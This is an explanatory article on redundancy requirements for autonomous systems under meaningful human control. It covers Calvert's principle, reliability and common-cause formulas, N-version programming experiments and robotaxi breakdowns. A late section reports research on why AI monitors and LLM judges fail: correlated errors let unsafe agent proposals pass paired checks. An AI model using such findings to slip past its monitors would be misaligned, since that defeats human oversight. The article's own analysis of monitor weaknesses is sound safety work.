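# Redundancy requirements for autonomous technologies under meaningful human control

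## What meaningful human control and redundancy are

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out its task with little or no human help. It is under meaningful human control when it responds to relevant human reasons and its actions trace back to people who understand it and know they are responsible for it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots and diagnostic software. Redundancy, an older idea from engineering, means having more than one way to perform a function, so that the function survives the loss of one. In 2025 Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, made redundancy a principle of meaningful human control.

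If the main computer of a driverless car fails while the car is moving, there is no driver to take over. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a car with a technical back-up instead. It has a separate emergency-stop system called Safe Halt alongside the normal driving software, and another component selects which trajectory to send to the steering and brakes. If normal driving fails, Safe Halt can bring the car to a stop. But the car is then standing in a lane with people in it, and somebody has to decide whether to move it and how to get them out.

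Over 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, the ride-hailing service of the technology company Baidu, ended up in roughly this position in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Traffic police began to receive reports of stalled cars at 8:57 that evening. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), an article on the website Oddity Central, describes passengers stuck for up to 90 minutes. Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unknown when the article appeared nine days later, so it is unclear whether a back-up system stopped the cars or they simply froze. In either case, the passengers needed someone or something else to take charge.

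### From weapons to a general theory

Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, called for meaningful human control in April 2013. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) was a reply to British policy. Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but the Ministry of Defence had written in its 2011 doctrine that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be lawful. Article 36 objected that the ministers' promise ruled out very little, because a human sets some parameters of the mission for even the most autonomous weapon. It therefore asked for human control over each individual attack, with three requirements: operators and planners must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a human must start the attack by a positive action;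 and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, pointed out that the shortened phrase could mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or attacks, and asked people to say which they meant. Roff and Moyes (2016) started from technology in general in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva. They argued that human control is stronger when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, when users have accurate information, when people can act and intervene in time, and when someone is accountable. Since all tools break, they wanted technology that degrades gracefully after a malfunction. Where a system runs faster than people can follow,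 they wanted a feature that lets "another system, process, or human" intervene.

The account that Calvert builds on came two years later, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They observed that policymakers and designers still lacked a detailed theory of meaningful human control, and drew on the philosophy of free will to develop one. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, an agoraphobic may see that someone in the street needs rescuing but be unable to make himself go out. He recognises the reason to act, but the mechanism behind his actions does not respond to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, which gave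 them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. A record of correct outputs is not enough to establish this, because the condition concerns what the system would do if the circumstances were different. For example, an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies sorted new pictures without error by detecting snow, which happened to be in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. For a driverless car, the relevant reasons are mainly the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road. The car can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators rather than those of its passenger. The reasons also need not be good ones. A weapon that carries out a deliberately unlawful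 attack exactly as its commander wishes can satisfy the condition.

The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for it. A drunk driver, for example, is in no state to be responsible at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to their decision to drink before driving. With autonomous systems, responsibility may trace back to a different person or to nobody. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In this case, no one person has both kinds of understanding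 that the condition requires.

A breakdown threatens both conditions. When the car's main computer fails, the car no longer responds to traffic rules or anything else, so tracking lapses unless another channel takes over. An engineer who designed the car may formally satisfy tracing by understanding it perfectly and accepting responsibility for it, yet may be asleep when it stalls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want more than a person to blame afterwards, and write that tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. But they set the minimum at one person and make no provision for that person's absence.

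### Back-ups for the machine and back-ups for control

Engineers count redundancy in channels. A channel is a person or machine that can perform a complete function, from sensing to action. Two identical computers can make two channels, but one bug in their shared software may stop both. Losing several channels to a single cause is called a common-cause failure. The usual defence is diversity, which means using channels that differ in design so that one flaw is less likely to disable them all.

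A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable danger. How much a back-up has to do depends on whether the system has a safe state within reach. After a fault, a fail-safe system goes to a safe state, while a fail-operational system keeps performing its function, at least long enough to reach one.

Stolte and colleagues compared definitions in the automotive literature and found them inconsistent. Some engineers call a system fail-operational even if it performs worse after a fault, and others do not. Stolte and colleagues propose a stricter scheme. For a given combination of faults $f$, they set $o(f)=1$ if the system is in a safe state and still performs its function, $o(f)=0$ if it is in a safe state but has stopped performing its function, and $o(f)=-1$ otherwise. The system is fail-safe for those faults if $o(f)=0$ and fail-unsafe if $o(f)=-1$. If $o(f)=1$,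 the system is fail-operational when its available performance, $p_a(f)$, is at least that of a fault-free system, $p_{nom}$, and "fail-degraded" when it is lower.

They apply this to steering with no mechanical link to a driver, in which two electric motors push the same steering rack. If motor A develops a fault and goes slack, motor A by itself is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque that the design calls for, and fail-degraded if B supplies less but enough to drive safely. The part and the whole therefore get different labels for the same fault. A label also holds only for the faults that someone has considered, and one overlooked combination is enough to invalidate it for the entire system.

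For vehicles, it is hard to define a safe state. Road-vehicle rules call it a minimal or mitigated risk condition, and the obvious candidate is a stationary car. Stolte and colleagues point out that one industry document, ISO/TR 4804, distinguishes a "minimal risk condition" from a "safe state", because the condition a car reaches after its emergency manoeuvre may still be too dangerous to count as safe. On 17 November 2026 a driverless car of the American company Waymo became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego, where standing still was dangerous because the crossing gates were down and the warning lights were flashing. The car reversed through the gate arm to get clear and damaged the barrier, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, which mentions no collision with a train.

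The redundancy described so far is redundancy of the machine. The second steering motor protects the steering but doesn't improve anyone's ability to direct the car, since both motors take their commands from the same control unit and would both carry out a wrong command. Redundancy of control protects the ability to notice that something is wrong, decide what should happen and make the system do it. A second remote supervisor (a person away from the vehicle who monitors it, advises it or can take control of it) adds redundancy of control but does not back up the steering.

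A car can have redundant components without having redundant human control. Its control arrangement includes all the people, machines, links and procedures used to steer, supervise and stop it, so a car with two of every component may still depend on a single person at a single desk. Technical redundancy and human control also overlap, as in Safe Halt, a machine that carries out people's earlier decision that the car should stop if normal driving fails.

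### Calvert's principle of redundancy

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) aims to turn the philosophical account into something that designers of any autonomous system could use. Calvert first reviewed how the concept is used in defence, automated driving and healthcare, three fields from a shortlist of seven in which safety is critical. Calvert then reviewed five related ideas, including the certification of systems and their operators, and "contestable AI", which people can challenge and correct. These ideas were chosen from the literature and in consultation with six experts. Calvert broke them into their elements, recombined the elements into principles, a method known as conceptual synthesis, and built a framework around the result. Calvert notes in the preprint that the method is meant to find key ideas, not to provide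 an exhaustive review. The paper gives reasons for thinking that redundancy belongs in the theory, but it has no experiment or data to test whether systems with more redundancy are under better control.

Two of the nine resulting principles are tracking and tracing. A third distinguishes "proximal" control, by the people and machines close to the operation, from "distal" control, by designers, regulators and society over longer periods. Under the next four, designers should consider the whole system with its parts, use the concept of meaningful human control for evaluation as well as design, keep updating both machines and people, and involve a broad range of stakeholders. The eighth is to set clear roles wherever humans and machines share control, and the ninth is "ensuring redundancy".

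Calvert discusses redundancy in four sentences, writing that it "does not currently exist in MHC [meaningful human control] theory" and that including it can increase the degree of such control. Designers choose whether to include it, and should weigh that choice against the consequences of a lack of control and how acceptable those consequences are.

The claim that redundancy is absent is right for the two conditions of 2018 but too strong for the literature as a whole, which discussed back-ups without giving them their own place in the theory. Roff and Moyes had already asked for graceful degradation and for intervention by another system. Calvert's own review describes a design method in which team members take over one another's tasks to improve resilience, and a proposal by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini that the human serve as a "fail-safe actor" over a weapon.

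Calvert's framework places the technology and its user at the centre, where they jointly control the system, with a remote controller or supervisor at the edge of this inner group. Designers, manufacturers, trainers and the operating environment surround this group, and government, regulators and society are further out. To apply the tracing condition, a designer follows the chain of control from each person to the machine and checks what that person knows and can do. The designer also considers redundancy at this step. The system's specification determines whether it needs back-ups and how many, and the list of available people and machines shows where they could come from. This fits Calvert's wording of the tracing condition, which requires people with "the ability to act" as well as understanding, so a sleeping engineer would not satisfy it.

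Under tracking, however, Calvert also mentions technical redundancy options for the autonomous system itself. This division makes sense because a second person maintains the link to a responsible human, while a second computer keeps the machine's behaviour in line with human reasons after the first fails.

The paper names four forms of back-up: the user, a remote supervisor ready to act when the joint control of user and machine weakens or fails, duplicated elements of the technology, and an AI system that monitors another. Calvert takes the last idea from work on contestable AI, in which a second automated system checks decisions and flags problems for human review. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends a similar approach for general-purpose AI, called "defence in depth", which uses several layers of safeguards and mixes human and automated monitoring where a human cannot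 practically follow every decision.

These four forms differ in how much back-up they provide. A user who can see the road and take the wheel is a complete channel, able to both detect a problem and correct it. A monitor that flags bad decisions can only detect the problem, so it adds no back-up unless someone is there to respond. In the driverless car the user is a passenger, so the first form is unavailable and the other three have to compensate.

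Calvert devotes only one sentence to how much redundancy a given technology needs, saying that requirements will differ between technologies, as will the levels that legislation demands. The paper contains no measure of redundancy, so a designer could not use it to rank a car with Safe Halt but no supervisor against one with a supervisor but no Safe Halt, or to calculate how much reliability either back-up adds. It also does not define any levels, although it reviews scales of autonomy for weapons, cars and surgical robots, and cites rules by Amoroso and Tamburrini that match the human control a weapon needs to its mission, location and manner of operation.

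The legal discussion covers the European Union's AI Act and related measures, concentrating on human oversight, accountability and transparency. Calvert does not specify which law should require which back-up for which system. The paper's worked example, AI diagnosis in a hospital, has the same gap. Physicians approve each diagnosis before treatment, and the software alerts them when its confidence is low, but Calvert assigns nobody to step in when a physician misses the alert.

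## How much reliability a back-up adds

Calvert's principle does not quantify the value of a back-up. Reliability engineers have had a way to do so since the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann was trying to build a reliable computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of aviation regulation, describes the solution he published in 1956, which was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the result that most of them produce. The combined system can then be more reliable than the individual machines.

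### Channels that fail independently

A car's emergency-stop channel might fail one in every hundred times it is needed, a failure probability of $p = 0.01$. With a second channel that can also stop the car by itself, the car fails to stop only if both channels fail. If the failures are independent, meaning that one channel's failure does not make the other's more likely, the probability of this is $p \times p = 0.0001$. A third such channel would reduce it to 0.000001.

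Under a two-out-of-three vote, the car stops if at least two of three channels signal a stop. The vote fails if exactly two channels fail, which can happen in three ways with a combined probability of $3p^2(1-p)$, or if all three fail, with probability $p^3$. The total is $3p^2 - 2p^3$, or 0.000298. This is about three times the failure probability of two channels when either can stop the car, even though the vote takes more equipment. The benefit of the third channel is that a false alarm from one faulty channel can no longer stop the car.

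Let $q$ be the probability that a channel calls for a stop when none is necessary. The same reasoning then gives both kinds of error for each arrangement, here with $p$ and $q$ both at 0.01:

| Arrangement | Fails to stop | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | $p$ = 0.01 | $q$ = 0.01 |
| Either of two can stop the car | $p^2$ = 0.0001 | $2q - q^2$ = 0.0199 |
| Both must agree | $2p - p^2$ = 0.0199 | $q^2$ = 0.0001 |
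| Two of three must agree | $3p^2 - 2p^3$ = 0.000298 | $3q^2 - 2q^3$ = 0.000298 |

With two channels, a designer has to choose which error to make rare. If either channel can stop the car, the car hardly ever misses an emergency but stops needlessly about twice as often as it would with one channel. If both must agree, it almost never stops needlessly but misses twice as many emergencies. The better choice depends on where the machine works, because a needless stop may be a nuisance in a car park and a serious danger on a motorway.

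These figures take $p$ as given. For a back-up that sits idle, $p$ depends on how often somebody tests it, because a fault can go unnoticed until the next test. If faults arise at a rate $\lambda$ and tests come at intervals of $T$, the chance that a channel is out of order grows from zero just after a test to about $\lambda T$ just before the next one, and averages $\lambda T/2$. If either of two channels is enough, the average chance that both are out of order is $(\lambda T)^2/3$. exida's *Frequently Asked Question*, a page from a company that certifies safety equipment, uses this formula for the independent part of the risk. A channel that breaks once in 50 years and is tested yearly has an average failure probability of 0.01, and a pair of them has 0.00013. Monthly tests bring the pair below 0.000001, which is better than adding a third channel and keeping the yearly test.

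Neglecting an idle back-up channel reduces the reliability it adds. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) criticised the rudder control of the Boeing 737, in which one sliding part did most of the work and another was held in reserve. Downer reports that the reserve part could fail undetected and leave the aircraft "a single failure away from disaster" for long periods.

### Shared failures and imperfect switches

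In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. Volcanic ash had clogged them, and they restarted only when the aircraft had descended below the ash cloud. Until then the industry had considered the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Multiplying the engines' small failure probabilities gives a tiny chance of losing all four, but only if the engines fail independently, and here the same ash stopped them all.

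The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include such common-cause failures. Beta ($\beta$) is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause which disables all the channels together. For two channels of which either suffices, the probability of failure is approximately

$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

The left-hand term is the probability of a failure from a shared cause, and the right-hand term is the probability that both channels fail separately. With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the total is $0.0005 + 0.0095^2$, or about 0.0006, which is six times the figure for independent channels. A third channel changes only the right-hand term, from $0.0095^2$ to $0.0095^3$, so the total falls only to about 0.0005. An independent third channel would reduce the risk by a factor of 100, but this one reduces it by about 15%. The total cannot fall below $\beta p$ however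 many channels the designer adds, so if 5% of failures have a shared cause, redundancy can reduce the risk of a single channel by at most a factor of 20.

PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide for users of reliability software, states that the model assumes a shared cause disables every channel in the group. In practice, a shared cause may leave one channel working, in which case a third channel helps more than the formula predicts.

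A back-up in reserve also needs something to notice the fault and hand over. Suppose this switch works with probability $s$, and the back-up fails with probability $r$ once the main channel has failed. The system fails if the main channel fails and then either the switch or the back-up does:

$$P = p\,\big[(1-s) + s\,r\big]$$

With 5% shared failures, $r$ is 0.00059 divided by 0.01, or 0.059. If the switch works 95% of the time, $P$ is about 0.0011. The second channel therefore makes the system about nine times more reliable, instead of the expected hundred times.

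The switch itself is hard to back up, because two switches would need something to decide between them. Downer quotes a report to the FAA which concludes that some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly". Voting has the same weakness. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models three AI agents whose answers go to a majority voter, and shows that adding agents can never bring the system's failure rate below the voter's.

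A switch is also likely to miss faults that its designers did not expect. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upwards because of a faulty accelerometer, an instrument that measures changes in speed. The accelerometer had a back-up, but the designers had assumed that a broken one would put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer misinterpreted.

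### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The formulas depend on an accurate value of $\beta$, which is particularly hard to establish for software. Hardware parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this explains much of the success of redundant hardware, and that redundancy does not automatically work as well for software, which fails because of design flaws. Two copies of a program have the same flaws. N-version programming is an attempt to avoid this problem. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output.

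In the 1980s engineers were already relying on separately written programs. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the results differed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more random cases and compared the output with that of a well-tested reference program.

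Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million cases at least two versions failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. To work out how many coincidences to expect if the versions failed independently, Knight and Leveson took each version's failure rate $p_i$ and calculated the probability that none fails on a given case, $P_0 = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{27})$, and the probability $P_1$ that exactly one fails. The probability that two or more fail is then $1 - P_0 - P_1$. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that this comes to about 127 coincidences over a million cases. The observed number was 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

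The programmers had made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked for only one of the two angles that put three points on a straight line, 0 and 180 degrees. Every shared fault found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and did not think the specification caused the faults. They limited their conclusion to this application and wrote that N-version programming might still work, though less well than the theory predicts.

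Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students defended it. Avizienis described the experiment as a measure of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered service. The Los Angeles group had written six versions of another program under stricter rules and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, which is what matters, and that the group had not reported a test for this. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran such a test on 20 other programs and confirmed Knight and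 Leveson's finding that the versions do not fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's reply also contains good evidence for diversity. In their experiment, a single version failed on average in 0.0007 of cases and a group of three in 0.00004, about 17 times less often. In NASA's experiment, a group of three failed 30 times less often than a single version. Few engineers would reject a seventeenfold improvement, even though Knight and Leveson's groups of three would have failed in only roughly 0.000001 of cases if the versions had failed independently.

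Mark Joseph, another critic, objected to the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions were wrong, while Joseph counted one only if the wrong answers were similar, since otherwise the system would detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can reach a safe state. Detecting a disagreement was enough for the signals in Gothenburg, which could turn red whenever the two programs disagreed, but a car that has to keep steering needs a correct answer.

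*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Different combinations of model, coding tool and programming language produced 48 working versions. At least two versions failed together in 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of them had calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because at least two of their members were wrong on the same cases.

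### Redundancy as proof

Regulators have a particular reason to hope that back-ups fail independently. The FAA requires safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years, and nobody can run a test for that long. But a manufacturer can test a part well enough to show that it fails with probability 0.0001, then install two. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.00000001. Downer argues that redundancy became so important to regulation because it lets engineers demonstrate reliability that no test could show, as well as achieve it.

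The demonstration is valid only if the two parts fail independently, and checking this at such low probabilities would require tests as long as those the calculation was meant to avoid. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli reach the same conclusion about software. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

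Downer's cases show how the assumption can fail. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance software produced a number too big for the computer to handle, so the computer shut down and passed control to an identical back-up, which ran the same software and shut down a few milliseconds later. The rocket veered off course and broke up 39 seconds into the flight.

Diversity might have saved Ariane 5, but it did not prevent a DC-10 from losing its controls in July 1989. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, with separate pumps and fluid reservoirs and differently designed power sources. When the engine in the tail exploded, shrapnel cut all three systems. The aviation industry had thought losing all three was impossible and had not trained pilots for it. The crew could still steer a little by varying the power of the two remaining engines,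 and some of the passengers survived.

An extra channel can make a machine less reliable, because a failing channel can damage the rest of the machine. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft to an explosion or to the failure of both engines is 2.8% per flight. With four engines, the chance that all of them fail is almost zero, but twice as many engines can explode, so the total rises to 3.9%. Boeing made a similar argument, with far smaller probabilities, for giving the 777 two engines.

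Regulators have a fairly good answer to these objections, because they do more than multiply failure probabilities. The FAA requires designers to keep engines apart and to enclose them in casings that can contain broken fan blades. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must have different people maintain each engine. Experiments also show that diverse channels are safer than identical ones, though nobody can say exactly how much safer. Above all, regulators insist that new aircraft closely resemble old ones whose safety record they know. Downer accepts that airliners generally turn out to be as safe as predicted, but credits the record of older aircraft more than the calculations.

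That answer is much weaker for a new kind of autonomous system, because it has no predecessors to resemble. Its regulator has to rely more on the calculation, and therefore on a value of $\beta$ for which there may be very little evidence.

### When one AI model checks another

Calvert's list of back-ups includes an AI system that monitors another. If the monitor tends to make the same mistakes as the system it checks, it will miss many of them.

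Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions to measure how similar their mistakes were. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have agreed a third of the time if they had chosen among them at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

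Asking more models does not guarantee a more reliable answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with those of 100 people. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

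$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only $1/\bar\phi$, or 2.6. People often disagree about sentences like these, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share. But Kohli obtained almost the same result on another task, in which the models chose the better of two answers.

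*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) converts Kohli's result into a beta factor ($\beta$) of about 0.46 for judges that each miss 10% of errors. The range expected under the international standard IEC 61508 for programmable electronics of diverse design is 0.005 to 0.05. At $\beta = 0.46$, two such judges would both miss $0.046 + 0.054^2$, or 4.9%, of errors. Adding the second judge therefore roughly halves the misses, whereas adding an independent one would cut them to a tenth.

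Even this may be optimistic, because it is based on correlations between pairs of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, a designer who tests models two at a time could badly underestimate how often they all fail together.

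Other results are more encouraging. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and check solutions. They measured a checker's benefit as how much the share of correct solutions rose when they kept only those the checker accepted. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from a checker in a different family. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among models from different families identified correct answers better than a single model checking its own, on all seven benchmarks. Some models share errors much more than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models.

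It is not clear whether better models will make better back-ups for one another. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among five AI-written programs achieved only 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. But the stronger models' failures were more distinctive in their data, the opposite of the trend Kim and colleagues found in multiple-choice questions. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies with more accurate ones. Since the lower limit on failures is $\beta p$, a pair of more accurate models can be safer even if they share a larger fraction of their remaining mistakes.

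A person may be a more independent check on a model than a second model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired human-written programs with AI-written ones, and its results suggest that programs written by commercial models tend to fail in different cases from human-written ones. Neither result shows that a person would notice a model's mistake in time to correct it.

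Giving a second checker different information may help more than using a different model. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tested pairs of checks that both had to approve an AI agent's proposal before it took effect. When the same model checked twice using the same data source, 74.2% of unsafe proposals got through. Using a different model for one check reduced this to 62.9%, while keeping the model and changing the source reduced it to 33.3%. Changing both reduced it to 22.9%. The advantage shrank when all the sources were bad, with 41.4% getting through even with two models and two sources. Aircraft designers apply the same principle when they measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. In a driverless car, a second model that receives the same camera images as the first may interpret them better, but it cannot detect a pedestrian who does not appear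 in them.

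## Why different technologies need different back-ups

A back-up channel that stops the machine works well for a warehouse robot but is useless for an airliner at cruising altitude. Calvert does not explain which properties of a technology determine the kind of back-up it needs. The reliability formulas do not show this either, because they give the probability that a back-up works only after someone has decided what it should do.

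### Seven questions

IFA (2017), a German institute for occupational safety, explains how machine builders use the standard ISO 13849-1 to grade the reliability that a protective function needs, from level a (lowest) to level e (highest). The designer asks whether the likely injury is irreversible or fatal, whether people are exposed to the hazard often or for long, and whether they would have little chance of escape. If all three answers are no, the function needs level a; if all are yes, it needs level e. An irreversible injury with rare exposure and a fair chance of escape gives level c. IFA's main example is a paper-cutting guillotine whose operator places the stack under the knife by hand. It needs level e and reaches it with redundant control logic whose channels are designed differently.

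The procedure assumes that the designer already knows what the protective function should do, which in a factory is often to stop the machine. It also looks at one machine at a time. A system that moves among the public, or that runs in thousands of copies, raises further questions. A workable order is:

1. Is there a safe state within reach, and how long does it take to get there?
2. How long after a fault does harm begin?
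3. How severe is the harm, and can anyone undo it?
4. Did the people at risk agree to it?
5. Can a person notice the fault?
6. Can a person reach the system, on the spot or over a link, in time to act?
7. How many units could fail at once?

Timing comes first because it determines whether the back-up may stop the system or has to keep it running. Let $t_s$ be the time the system needs to reach a safe state, and $t_h$ the time from the fault to the harm. If $t_s$ is shorter than $t_h$, a fail-safe design is enough. If $t_s$ is longer, the design must be fail-operational, and the back-up must take over within $t_h$. A second computer that is already running can take over in a fraction of a second, but a person who must first look up and work out what is happening often takes longer.

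A long $t_s$ also requires a more reliable back-up. Suppose a back-up channel fails once in 10,000 hours of running. The chance that it fails during a ten-second stop is about 0.0000003. The chance that it fails during a three-hour flight to the nearest airport is 0.0003, roughly a thousand times higher.

Severity and consent determine how much risk may remain. The machine builders' procedure leaves out consent but includes the operator's skill, because a skilled operator may be able to avoid the hazard. Unlike a pedestrian, a warehouse worker has been trained and has taken a job among robots. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) cites a technical report on robots in public places that calls for a minimum distance from "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected, and untrained bystanders".

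A person counts as a back-up channel only if they can notice the fault and reach the system. The number of units that could fail together also matters, because one supervisor may be able to rescue any one car in a fleet but not all of them at once.

### Five systems compared

| System | Is stopping safe? | From fault to harm | Can a person notice and step in? | What could fail together | What the back-up has to do |
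|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled warehouse robot | Yes, almost anywhere | Seconds | Yes, trained staff are nearby | Robots in one building | Stop the robot |
| Driverless taxi | Usually, but not on rail tracks or in a fast lane | Seconds or less | Passengers may notice but cannot drive; a remote supervisor needs a working link | A city's fleet | Drive to a place where stopping is safe |
| Airliner | No, it has to land first | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but only the crew on board | Usually one aircraft, unless a design flaw affects all | Keep flying, perhaps for hours |
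| Loitering weapon | Calling off the attack usually is | Seconds, once it attacks | Often not: a wrong target may look right, and an enemy may jam the link | Weapons with the same software | Call off the attack |
| Diagnostic software | For the computer, but the patient still needs a diagnosis | Hours to years | Only if someone examines the case independently | Every hospital with the same version | Catch wrong answers and supply a diagnosis by other means |

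A warehouse robot is harder to make safe if it walks on two legs instead of rolling on wheels. A two-legged robot has to balance actively, and Prather and Keller point out that it may fall over even with every joint braked and the power off. The average humanoid in their survey weighs 66 kg. To reach a safe state, it may need to make extra movements, such as shifting its weight, which can also endanger someone nearby. It therefore needs enough power, sensing and control still working to get down safely, although it does the same job in the same building as the wheeled robot. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the existing international standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such machines. ISO, its international counterpart, has drafted a separate standard for them in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

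Whether a driverless taxi can stop safely depends on the street and on how many other cars stop too. Stolte and colleagues observe that judging whether a stopped car is in a safe state requires considering the other road users, who have to adapt to it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco, which at one point affected 130,000 customers, put out traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

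The cars could treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm the choice. Stanford CIS, an internet research centre, quotes Waymo as saying that the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog of unanswered ones. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. The roboticist Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service earlier.

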